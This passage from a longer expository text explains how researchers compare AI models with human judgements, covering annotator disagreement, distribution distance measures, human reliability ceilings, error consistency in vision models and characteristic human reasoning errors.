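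When two people judge whether remarks are offensive, their disagreements can look the same in the labels but have different causes. They may always disagree about "You're being ridiculous" because one has a lower threshold for offence, which is a difference in belief. Or they may both consider sarcasm offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss", which is a difference in reliability.

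To distinguish annotators' beliefs from their reliability, researchers have to question them again. Chew and colleagues used the VariErr data, in which four annotators labelled 500 items and returned two months later to judge the explanations. This let the researchers define an error either as a label that differed from the consensus or as one that its own annotator later rejected.

When an error meant departing from the consensus, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). They varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05) when an error meant a label that the annotator later rejected. On ambiguous items, the odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times as high, but the odds that annotators would reject their own labels were about a third lower. The ninefold increase is partly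 a result of the method, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. The lower odds of self-rejection suggest that people who disagree about an ambiguous item mostly stand by their labels.

Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this dataset reflects stable differences between annotators more than a single truth that people sometimes miss. Their own test gives this mixed support. They reasoned that if people hold different truths, certain pairs of annotators should reliably accept or reject each other's labels. These pairings did matter, but they accounted for a variance of only 0.23, compared with 0.94 for differences between items. The largest component, at 1.16, was differences between the people judging the labels, which may only mean that some were stricter than others. All the figures about people are rough because there were only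 four annotators.

The framework is still useful for deciding what a human-like system should reproduce. The system should reflect stable differences in belief and the difficulty that an item poses for everyone. Momentary slips are harder to place. A model of human arithmetic should sometimes fail to carry a digit, because that is a typical human mistake. It need not reproduce wrong button presses caused by a slow-loading page, because they are unrelated to how people add.

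### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Suppose people split 60/40 on every item of a test, and the answer key lists the majority's answer. One model always gives the majority answer. Another gives it on 60 per cent of its runs and the minority answer on the rest. Against the key, the first model scores 100 per cent and the second scores 60 per cent, although the second reproduces the split among people.

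Total variation distance compares the response distributions instead. For each possible answer, take the difference between the share of people and the share of the model's runs that gave it, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the sum:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |P(k) - Q(k)|.$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The majority model gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(|0.6-1| + |0.4-0|) = 0.4$, and the copy gets 0. Some researchers omit the factor of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which makes the majority model's distance 0.8.

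Another common measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$, which measures how badly the distribution $Q$ predicts answers drawn from $P$. If $P$ is people's answers and $Q$ is the model's, the KL divergence is infinite when people sometimes give an answer that the model never gives, as happens with the majority model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, which here is 80/20. The KL divergence from this average is 0.15 bits for the people and 0.32 bits for the majority model, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of these, about 0.24 bits. The copy again gets 0.

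| Model | Accuracy against the majority label | Total variation distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 100% | 0.4 | 0.24 bits |
| Reproduces the 60/40 split | 60% | 0 | 0 |

So the ranking depends entirely on whether the target is the majority label or the spread of answers.

Neither distance takes into account that some answers are closer together than others. That is fine for names of colours but not for rating scales. If everyone rates a remark 4 out of 5, a model that says 5 and a model that says 1 both have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. Earth mover's distance, also known as Wasserstein distance, treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other. The model that says 5 is one step away and the model that says 1 is three steps away. On a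 scale with equal steps, the distance equals

$$\sum_k |F(k) - G(k)|,$$

where $F(k)$ and $G(k)$ are the shares of people and of runs at or below point $k$.

Earth mover's distance also separates the groups from the start of the section. Among the certain but divided people, 60 per cent rate the dress 100 and 40 per cent rate it 0. A model that always gives a rating of 60 has the same average, but to match these people, 60 per cent of its ratings would have to move 40 points and 40 per cent would have to move 60 points, a distance of $24 + 24 = 48$ points. The measure treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but people may not use the scale that way.

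Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, applied distribution measures to multimodal models, which take in images or video as well as text. Annotators answered five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts connected with a 2024 state election in Germany. They largely agreed on whether a post was political and whether it concerned the state of Saxony, so the researchers scored the models against majority labels on these two questions. Annotators agreed much less on the other three, such as whether a post was intolerant. For those, the researchers compared each model's answers over five runs with the distribution of the annotators' answers.

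Google's Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters recognised political posts equally well, both with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.95. On intolerance, the smaller model was much closer to the annotators, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.13 against 0.22. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models often capture human disagreement better than the largest ones. The Gemma results fit this well, but in Qwen 2.5 VL, the other family they tested, the medium-sized model was closer only on intolerance, and the largest was slightly closer on the other two questions. The study covers one dataset and two model families that newer ones have since replaced, so its lasting result is that a model's score on cases where people agree is a poor guide to how well it matches them where they disagree.

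### The human reliability ceiling

No model should be expected to match human data perfectly, because a second group of people wouldn't either. A model's fit can be compared with the human reliability ceiling, which measures how well one group predicts another.

Suppose 40 people rate each item on a test. Split them at random into two groups of 20, work out each group's average rating for every item, and correlate the two lists of averages. This is the split-half correlation, $r$. Say it comes to 0.6. That figure is too low for the full group, since averages over 20 people are noisier than averages over 40. The Spearman–Brown correction estimates the correlation between two groups of the full size:

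$$\frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{1.2}{1.6} = 0.75.$$

The formula follows from the definition of reliability as the share of variance in observed scores that comes from true differences. Let the true differences between items have variance $V$ and the noise in a half-group's averages have variance $s$. Then $r = V/(V+s)$. Doubling the number of people halves the noise variance, so the reliability of the full group is $V/(V+s/2)$, which simplifies to $2r/(1+r)$.

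A model whose predictions correlate at 0.70 with the averages of all 40 people is close to the ceiling of 0.75, the correlation expected for another 40 people, even though it is well below 1. A model can also exceed this ceiling. If it predicted the true values exactly, its correlation with the noisy averages would be $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. That wouldn't make it more human-like than people, because the higher score would come from avoiding the sampling noise that affects a second group's averages.

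Averages are only part of the target, because people can disagree on individual items even when the ceiling for averages is high. Distances between distributions need a human reference too. If 60% of a population would say blue and we ask ten people, the share who say blue will differ from 0.6 by about 0.12 on average. Two separate groups of ten will differ from each other by about 0.17. A model that matched the population exactly could therefore show a total variation distance of 0.12 from a sample of ten people. With 100 people, the expected gap between the sample and the population falls to about 0.04.

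### How many people to ask

Benchmark makers usually collect one to five ratings per item. In the Google Research report *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) say that this is often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. A benchmark maker who can afford 1,000 ratings could have five people rate each of 200 items or 20 people rate each of 50. Adding items generally helps more when the metric is accuracy against the majority vote, while adding raters helps more when it is total variation distance.

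These results come from simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used datasets in which several people had labelled each item, for example as toxic or offensive, to generate artificial items with realistic levels of disagreement. Model A drew its answers from the same probabilities as the simulated people, while Model B drew from those probabilities blended with 10 to 40 per cent noise. The researchers then varied the number of items and raters and checked whether a statistical test could detect that A was better. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item.

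Model A copies the population perfectly, which no real model does. It may take more ratings to tell two imperfect models apart, or to estimate how much a single model differs from people. The thousand ratings are better read as a minimum for a fairly easy comparison.

The number of raters needed also depends on what researchers want to know about the spread. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) examines models that learn from soft labels on ChaosNLI. About ten annotators per item gave 87 to 95 per cent of the possible improvement in matching the human distributions. The models needed between 20 and 50 to do their best at ranking items by how much people disagree. Adding the same amount of artificial uncertainty to every label worked less well than using real soft labels, because it carries no information about which items divide people.

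### Matching a population without resembling anyone

A model that says blue on 60 runs and white on 40 exactly matches the distribution of answers in the certain but divided population, but it behaves unlike any person in that population, because each person gives the same answer every time. The model that always says blue is more like a person in that respect. Total variation distance doesn't reflect this because it compares the share of people who gave each answer with the share of runs that did, without measuring whether an individual would repeat their answer.

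The mismatch can become extreme when there are several questions. Suppose 60 people see blue in all ten of a set of photographs like The Dress, and 40 see white in all ten. A model that chooses blue with probability 0.6, separately for each photograph, has a distance of 0 on every item. But the chance that a run gives blue ten times is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6 per cent, and the chance of white ten times is about 0.01 per cent. More than 99 per cent of runs mix blue and white, which no person does. If we treat each complete set of ten answers as a single response, the total variation distance is 0.99.

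As the objection says, matching human response distributions item by item doesn't make a system like a person, but those distributions may still be what someone wants to know. A company can use the model above to predict how many customers will choose each colour, but a psychologist can't use it to simulate participants, because a real participant's answers to different questions are related. Ying and colleagues distinguish a model of one person's strategies and errors from a model of the overall pattern across many people. They recommend checking how answers to related questions correlate, and whether the model can predict, for example, how a utilitarian would answer a moral question. Researchers can give a model a persona or ask it to estimate the human distribution directly, but either method changes what a single run represents.

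### Whose responses count

The majority label can change with the people and the conditions. The 57 per cent who saw blue and black were mostly American online workers who viewed a reduced image on a computer. White and gold was more common among women and older people, and when the image was larger. The odds of reporting white and gold instead of blue and black rose by about 2 per cent per year of age, which more than doubles them between the ages of 20 and 60. Participants in India were less likely than Americans to give either of the two main answers. In an open poll on BuzzFeed, more than two thirds chose white and gold.

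*Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs* (2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, objects to the human data researchers use when testing how large language models (LLMs) represent concepts. The data typically come from narrow, Western populations, but researchers treat them as a universal standard, even though cross-cultural studies have found that culture affects how people think as well as what they think about. The paper argues that models trained on text from all over the world shouldn't be expected to think like one small part of the world's population. It adds that a model's answers can shift with minor changes in the prompt, whereas these tests were meant for stable structures in human minds. It attributes contradictory findings across studies to both problems, and calls for evaluations designed for systems trained on diverse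 global data.

The point about narrow samples is convincing. If all the participants were American students, a good match can show only that a model responds like American students. This is a reason to name the population and test others, but it doesn't make the comparison misguided. Whether a model responds like American students has to be tested, whatever one would expect from its training data. Even a diverse training set isn't an even sample of humanity, so we can't tell from it which population a model will resemble.

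Sensitivity to prompts is a difficulty, but people's answers also shift with the format, as they did when students matched colours instead of naming them. The useful comparison is between the sizes of the two shifts. If rewording a question changes the answers of 5 per cent of people but changes the answer in 40 per cent of a model's runs, the model isn't human-like in this respect.

Another ICML position paper, *Stop evaluating AI with human tests, develop principled, AI-specific tests instead* (2026), makes a related objection to intelligence and personality tests. Psychologists calibrate these tests for a particular human population, so we can't assume they measure the same thing in a machine. This is a strong objection to concluding from a questionnaire that a model is extroverted. It is much weaker against the claim that the model answers the questionnaire as a certain group of people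 do, because that claim is only about responses.

Pooling answers from participants everywhere would not settle whose responses count. If everyone in one country answers yes to a question and everyone in another answers no, a pooled sample with equal numbers from each splits 50/50. A model that reproduces this split has a total variation distance of 0 from the pool but 0.5 from either country. Researchers would see this mismatch if they reported the results for each group separately.

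## Shared errors in object recognition

People and vision models both misidentify pictures, and researchers can check whether they misidentify the same ones. Object recognition suits this comparison because most of the pictures have a correct label that doesn't depend on what viewers think they show. For example, the correct label for a silhouette traced from a photograph of a bear is "bear", even if most people take it for a dog.

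The idea of comparing responses one stimulus at a time comes from research on hearing. In 1964 the psychologist David Green argued that psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, should try to predict a person's response to each individual stimulus. For example, a theory of hearing should predict which faint tones a listener will miss, not just how many. According to Geirhos and colleagues, Green also expected accuracy to stop being a good way to judge models of perception once the models became more advanced.

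### How error consistency works

Error consistency compares the responses of two observers, each a person or a model, to the same images. Researchers mark every response right or wrong. The observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. As explained earlier, if the observers' accuracies are $p$ and $q$ and their errors are unrelated, we should expect an agreement of

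$$c_{exp} = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

A kappa of 1 means that the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images. If their errors are unrelated, kappa is 0, and if they tend to err on different images, it is negative. Here are two made-up pairs of observers who each see 1,000 images:

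| | Both 75% accurate | Both 96% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each observer | 250 | 40 |
| Errors they share | 175 | 5 |
| Shared errors to expect by chance | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 93% |
| Agreement to expect by chance | 62.5% | 92.3% |
| Kappa | 0.6 | 0.09 |

The second pair agrees on more images but has a much lower kappa, because nearly all of its agreement comes from images that both observers get right. When one of them makes an error, the other usually doesn't.

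### The label and the wrong answer

Error consistency is much more informative than a pair of scores, but it still depends on an external label to define an error. Suppose a person calls a blurred picture a dog and a model calls it a knife. If the label is "dog", the person is right and the model is wrong, so they disagree. If the label is "bear", both are wrong, so the same two responses count as agreement. A question such as who is most to blame for a bad outcome has no external label, so there are no errors to compare until somebody decides what the right answer is.

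The measure also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. Misclassification agreement addresses this by applying kappa to the answers on only the images that both observers got wrong, as Xu, Dickens and colleagues explain in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026). Suppose a person and a model are both wrong on the same 40 images and give the same wrong answer to 22 of them, or 55 per cent. If the agreement expected by chance is 10 per cent, given how often each of them uses each answer on those images, the misclassification agreement is $(0.55 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.10) = 0.5$.

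Misclassification agreement needs the label too, to identify the errors. It also needs more than two answer options, since two observers who are both wrong on a two-option question must have chosen the same answer. Researchers can avoid labels by applying kappa to all the answers, right and wrong, as they normally do outside this field. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, mention a recent measure for language models that does something similar, though it still adjusts for the models' accuracy.

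### People and the networks of the 2010s

Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare people with 16 standard convolutional neural networks, all trained on ImageNet to recognise objects. Convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters, were the dominant vision models of the 2010s.

On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both right about 96 per cent of the time, which leaves few errors to compare. So the researchers mostly relied on altered images from an earlier experiment: 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 "cue-conflict" images. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Ten people took part in each experiment. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

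The study also included CORnet-S, a network that its designers had modelled on the primate visual system. It contains recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the network, and many vision scientists thought that ordinary networks needed these to work more like the brain. CORnet-S had the best results on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, and its designers called it the "current best model" of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. These were the average error consistencies on the cue-conflict images:

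| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (a network from 2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 (a standard network) and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made almost the same errors as an ordinary network and shared hardly any with people beyond chance. Networks with different designs shared more errors with each other than people did. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made errors that were no closer to people's on line drawings or cue-conflict images, but somewhat closer on silhouettes.

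Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. Their responses clearly differ, but differences in accuracy may account for some of this. On silhouettes, people were right 75 per cent of the time and the networks 54 per cent. Two observers with those scores can agree on at most 79 per cent of the images, so their kappa can't be higher than 0.56. The effect may be larger for cue-conflict images, because people usually go by shape and networks of this kind go by texture. If shape counts as correct, the networks score far below people, and this alone keeps kappa low.

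A larger follow-up in 2021 compared 52 models with people on 17 kinds of altered image, usually with four to six people for each kind. It became a benchmark called model-vs-human. The model whose errors came closest to people's was a version of CLIP, trained on images paired with text. But people's errors were still more like each other's than like any model's.

### What a kappa means, and how precise it is

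Kappa has a simple interpretation when two observers are equally accurate. Suppose a model copies a person's result (right or wrong) on a share $s$ of the images, and on the rest it is right as often as the person but independently. They agree on all the copied images and on a share $c_{exp}$ of the others, so

$$\kappa = \frac{s + (1-s)\,c_{exp} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}} = s.$$

A kappa of 0.6 is therefore what we would see if the model copied the person on 60 per cent of the images. Klein and colleagues suggest this as a way to picture how strong a given level of consistency is, though no copying has to take place.

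The interpretation breaks down when the accuracies differ. Imagine a model that starts out right and wrong on exactly the same images as a person who scores 75 per cent. It then learns to recognise some of the images it used to miss, and makes no new errors:

| Model's accuracy | Agreement with the person | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 1 |
| 85% | 90% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.27 |
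| 100% | 75% | 0 |

Kappa falls to 0 even though every error the model makes is still one the person makes too. A model can therefore score as less similar to people only because it is more accurate than they are. Its responses have become less human-like, but the lower kappa is not evidence that it recognises objects in a different way.

Klein and colleagues show that the problem disappears if people are right on exactly half the images, because kappa then equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy. In practice they recommend images on which accuracy is around 75 per cent, and no more than 90 per cent, partly because participants lose motivation when a task is too hard.

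They also recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, since kappa is very noisy. If two observers each miss six of 160 images (about 4 per cent), having one more of those errors in common would make them agree on two more images and raise kappa by about 0.16. At 75 per cent accuracy, the same change would raise it by only about 0.03. Even with 400 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference between people and models in the 2021 study.

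That study and others had published kappas without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of images at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the kappas. They did this 10,000 times. The gap between people and models remained clear, but many of the differences between models did not. No model's interval was clearly separate from those of the models next to it in the ranking.

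The ranking as a whole was more stable than that may suggest. Its average correlation with the bootstrapped rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.88. Tau is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 94 per cent of pairs kept their order, not 88 per cent as Klein and colleagues infer. We can trust the benchmark to separate the top of the list from the bottom, but not neighbours. In Brain-Score, any of the top ten models could have been the second best. That analysis involved some guesswork because the models' responses to individual images were no longer available.

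### Blurred images and newer models

The gap has narrowed since 2021, and part of it depends on how much detail the models see. Imagen, a Google model that generates pictures from text, had a higher error consistency with people than any earlier model when researchers used it to classify images. One explanation was that learning to generate images leads to more human-like vision than learning to label them. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave a simpler explanation in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, which is that Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels and so removes the fine detail.

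They gave a large version of CLIP, which only labels images, the same disadvantage. It classified the model-vs-human images after the researchers had either shrunk or blurred them, without any further training:

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| CLIP, shrunken images | 0.35 | 75% |
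| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |

Blurring halved the gap that remained between models and people after Imagen. It also reduced CLIP's accuracy to the human average, which may have helped narrow the gap. Wolff and colleagues chose the blur strength that worked best on this benchmark, so the result is probably slightly inflated. But they also tried a filter based on older measurements of how well people see briefly shown coarse and fine patterns. That filter was designed without using the benchmark, and it gave almost the same result, 0.365.

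This is good evidence that the comparison had been uneven. The participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to take in much fine detail, while CLIP had every pixel. The viewing conditions therefore caused some of the errors that people made and CLIP didn't.

Wolff and colleagues also calculated that the highest average error consistency a model could have with people on the benchmark is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67 per cent. This is above the human figure of 0.43 because people differ from each other, while a model could match the most typical human result on each image. As a model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent, its error consistency has to approach 0.

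On silhouettes, four models in *More Accurate, Less Human* matched the human pattern of errors despite being more accurate than people. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.589 with the group of ten observers, and three OpenAI models were also above the human average: GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). When the study compared each observer with the other nine, the highest kappa was 0.616, so Claude Opus 4.6 is within the human range.

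There were only 80 silhouettes, far fewer than the recommended 1,000, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human average. We can't tell from the data which of the four models is the most human-like.

Likeness to humans on silhouettes didn't carry over to other tasks. In one, people and models saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6 made the most common human choice 40 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for always picking the same position. GPT-5.5 did best, at 56 per cent. Both models were well below the human benchmark, as the most common human choice was 86 per cent consistent on retesting.

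How closely a model's errors match people's can depend on how long people look at the image. Kang and colleagues also compared errors in their experiment on viewing conditions. Some of the models, including CLIP, process the image without using the question and then compare the two. On average, these models' errors overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed the image before seeing the question. Models that read the image and the question together made errors more like those of people who could look for as long as they wanted.

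The accuracy of models like CLIP was enough to predict roughly how much they overlapped with the glimpsing participants, so this overlap doesn't show that CLIP sees the way people do at a glance. The other models' overlap with the unhurried participants is more interesting because it was greater than their accuracy predicted. The human standard also changed. The average kappa between one participant and the majority of the others rose from 0.37 after a glimpse to 0.63 when people saw the question first and had unlimited time.

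### Mild and severe distortion

When researchers distort images, they have to decide how much distortion to apply. The settings for different distortions, such as a blur of strength 5 and a contrast of 5 per cent, are not on a common scale. If a model is close to people on blurred images but far from them on faded ones, that may be because one set was harder.

Xu and colleagues therefore measure distortion by how much it reduces human accuracy. They convert each accuracy $a$ to a logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out differences close to 100 per cent. A distortion's score is its average logit minus the average for undistorted images, divided by the standard deviation for undistorted images. The undistorted average was 2.14, or about 89 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. A distortion that lowered accuracy to 70 per cent would have a logit of 0.85 and a score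 of $(0.85 - 2.14)/0.28 \approx -4.6$. One that lowered it to 50 per cent would score about $-7.6$.

Xu and colleagues applied this scale to 14 of the image sets in model-vs-human and found four clusters of difficulty, which were nearly undistorted, mild, severe and extreme. In the extreme cluster, people were guessing and agreed so little that there was no human pattern for a model to match, so the researchers left these images out of the comparison with models. They argue that the data may not support the conclusions of earlier studies that averaged over such images.

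They then compared people with 31 models. These included convolutional networks; vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other; and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images and text. Each model's score combined its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, as a fraction of the agreement between people.

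Under mild distortion, vision-language models and convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were. Under severe distortion, vision-language models and vision transformers were closer than convolutional networks, whose agreement with people sometimes fell almost to zero. Vision-language models aligned with people most consistently, but no model overall agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract matches its results.

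The change in ranking with the level of distortion matters more than which type of model ranks first. Someone who tested only mildly distorted images would conclude that convolutional networks fail more like people than vision transformers do, and someone who tested only severely distorted ones would conclude the opposite.

It is less clear that the type of model is responsible. Most of the convolutional networks and transformers were trained on the standard ImageNet collection, while the vision-language models were trained on far larger and more varied data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of design and training. The models are also fairly old, and the study included none of the four that matched people on silhouettes. Its finding that no model reaches the human level applies to the models it tested, but it is based on a much wider range of images than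 the silhouettes.

Misclassification agreement gave information that error consistency missed. When images had very low contrast, people largely agreed on which ones they could recognise, but their wrong answers had little in common, since a nearly invisible picture doesn't suggest any particular alternative. When images were mildly distorted by one of the methods that scramble them locally, people agreed less than usual on which images were hard, but when two people got the same image wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer.

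Xu and colleagues call such shared mistakes "false leads" and found them more often under mild distortion than under severe distortion. Models gave some of the same wrong answers as people. Giving the same wrong answer is stronger evidence of likeness than failing on the same image, because there are 15 wrong answers to choose from and the error-consistency calculation treats them all alike.

### Accuracy and the fit to biological vision

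In the early 2010s, vision networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting how neurons respond in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in object recognition. To measure this, researchers record the neurons' responses to a set of images, find a weighted combination of a network's units that predicts those responses, and test it on new images. For some years, the results suggested that better vision models would automatically be better models of the brain.

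Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that this relationship has reversed. In the Brain-Score data, networks fit neurons better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70 per cent, where the best explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Networks more accurate than that fit the neurons less well.

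The researchers found the same pattern in neural recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. They tested hundreds of networks. On a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, 111 of them matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

A third comparison used an online game called ClickMe, in which players highlighted the parts of a picture they thought most useful for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these highlights with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The match again improved with the networks' accuracy up to a point and then fell sharply. Some of the more accurate networks relied on backgrounds or watermarks, which players had mostly ignored.

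These trends follow the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, and those networks also differ in design, size and training data, so the trends don't show that accuracy itself makes the fit worse. Linsley and colleagues improved the fit by training networks to rely on the parts of the image that people had highlighted. A decline therefore isn't inevitable, but aiming only for higher accuracy can't be relied on to produce a better model of the brain.

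A model's fit to neurons also can't replace a comparison of its responses with people's, because a model can become more like people in one respect while becoming less like them in another. CORnet-S predicted brain activity better than other models, but it made the same kinds of errors as an ordinary network. Linsley and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which networks' errors became more like people's as accuracy rose.

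### When few errors remain

Newer models make so few errors on everyday scenes that comparing their errors with people's is becoming difficult. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) had nine models from 2017 to 2025 describe 200 images. Half were simple scenes from a standard collection, and half were film stills of complex social situations, such as a boy who laughs and yelps while a nurse gives him an injection.

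Twenty people described each image, and 50 others voted for the best descriptions. The researchers used the winning description as the standard and measured how close in meaning the other descriptions were to it. On the film stills, the four oldest models did worse than even the lowest-ranked people. The five newer models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, did about as well as the highest-ranked people.

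Murlidaran and Eckstein also sorted the models' errors into types. A model could overlook an important object, misidentify it, recognise it but leave it out of the description, or mention something that wasn't there. The newer models hardly made any of these errors. This is real progress, but the study didn't check whether models and people had trouble with the same images, so it doesn't show that they fail alike. It also compared the models' descriptions with a person's, and counted an object as important only if that person had mentioned it. A model could therefore lose marks for describing something else that was in the scene.

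One difference persisted even in the newest models, which sometimes relied on different parts of an image than people did. The researchers tested this by covering a third of each image at a time and measuring how much the descriptions changed. If covering the nurse changed people's descriptions a lot but barely affected a model's, the model was relying on other parts of the scene. The difference appeared on simple scenes as well as film stills, though the result is rough for any single image because it rests on a correlation across three covered regions. The difference had relatively little effect on how close the descriptions were to the standard, so a score for the descriptions would mostly not reflect it.

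## Characteristic errors in human reasoning

In reasoning, as in object recognition, wrong answers are often more informative than right ones. There are usually many ways to get a problem wrong, but people tend to make the same few errors. Psychologists use these errors to work out how people reason, and they can also be used to help test whether an AI system responds as people do.

### Predicting whether a tower will fall

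In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) showed 13 people 60 towers, each a random stack of ten blocks, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether each tower would fall. People were correct 66 per cent of the time, as judged by a computer simulation of what the blocks would really do.

Battaglia and colleagues proposed that people run a rough simulation in their heads, like the physics engine in a video game. They built a model that works this way. It shifts the blocks slightly at random, because a viewer can't see exactly where each one is, adds a random push about as strong as a light tap, and calculates what gravity will do. Its answer is the proportion of blocks that fell, averaged over many runs.

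The noisy model's answers correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings. The exact simulation's answers correlated at only 0.64, although they were always correct on this test because they were used as the answer key. A model with a perfect score was therefore a much worse model of people than one that makes mistakes. The researchers chose the amount of noise that best fitted people's answers, which gives the noisy model some advantage. But similar amounts worked nearly as well, and the same model also fitted people's answers in four other tasks.

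One tower in the experiment stands, but almost any slightly different arrangement of its blocks would collapse. The noisy model predicts that it will almost certainly fall, and people rated it among the least stable towers.

*A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference* gives a similar explanation for why taller objects look more likely to fall. It suggests that people's sense of which way is down varies slightly around the true direction. A solid block tips over when gravity is off vertical by more than $\arctan(w/h)$, where $w$ is its width and $h$ its height. This angle is 27 degrees for a block twice as tall as it is wide, but only 6 degrees for one ten times as tall. Small errors about which way is down would therefore make people expect the taller block to fall much more often.

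Noise doesn't explain every mistake people make about physics. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* reports that people consistently overestimate how much an object's mass affects how fast it falls, even when they can handle the real objects. Uncertainty about an object's position wouldn't cause this error. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* leaves open the possibility that people also use rules instead of simulations.

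### When belief and logic conflict

Logic puzzles produce some of the best-known human errors. Here is an example:

- All flowers need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore, roses are flowers.

All three statements are true, but the third doesn't follow from the first two. If we replace "roses" with "cats", the first two statements are still true but the conclusion is false. By an answer key based on logic, the correct answer is to reject the argument, but many people accept it because they already believe the conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time. People also rejected some valid arguments because the conclusion was unbelievable, but this effect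 was weaker.

A single score can hide belief bias completely. Suppose a test has equal numbers of four kinds of argument, and compare someone who judges purely by belief with someone who flips a coin:

| Argument | Judges by belief | Flips a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 100% right | 50% right |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 0% | 50% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 0% | 50% |
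| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 100% | 50% |
| Whole test | 50% | 50% |

Lampinen and colleagues compared people with language models of the time, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on newly written problems. On syllogisms (short arguments like the one about roses), people and all the models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logically correct one. The models also tended to do worse on the problems that people found hard, even among problems of the same kind.

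The study included the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. People often choose D and 3, the cards the rule mentions, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break it. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that people who drink alcohol must be at least 21.

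People and models both did better with realistic rules like this, but their mistakes differed. The models were less likely than people to pick the two cards the rule mentions, and more likely to pick an irrelevant card like F. The models' wrong answers also depended partly on the scoring method, so the difference in mistakes is less certain than the finding that realistic rules helped both.

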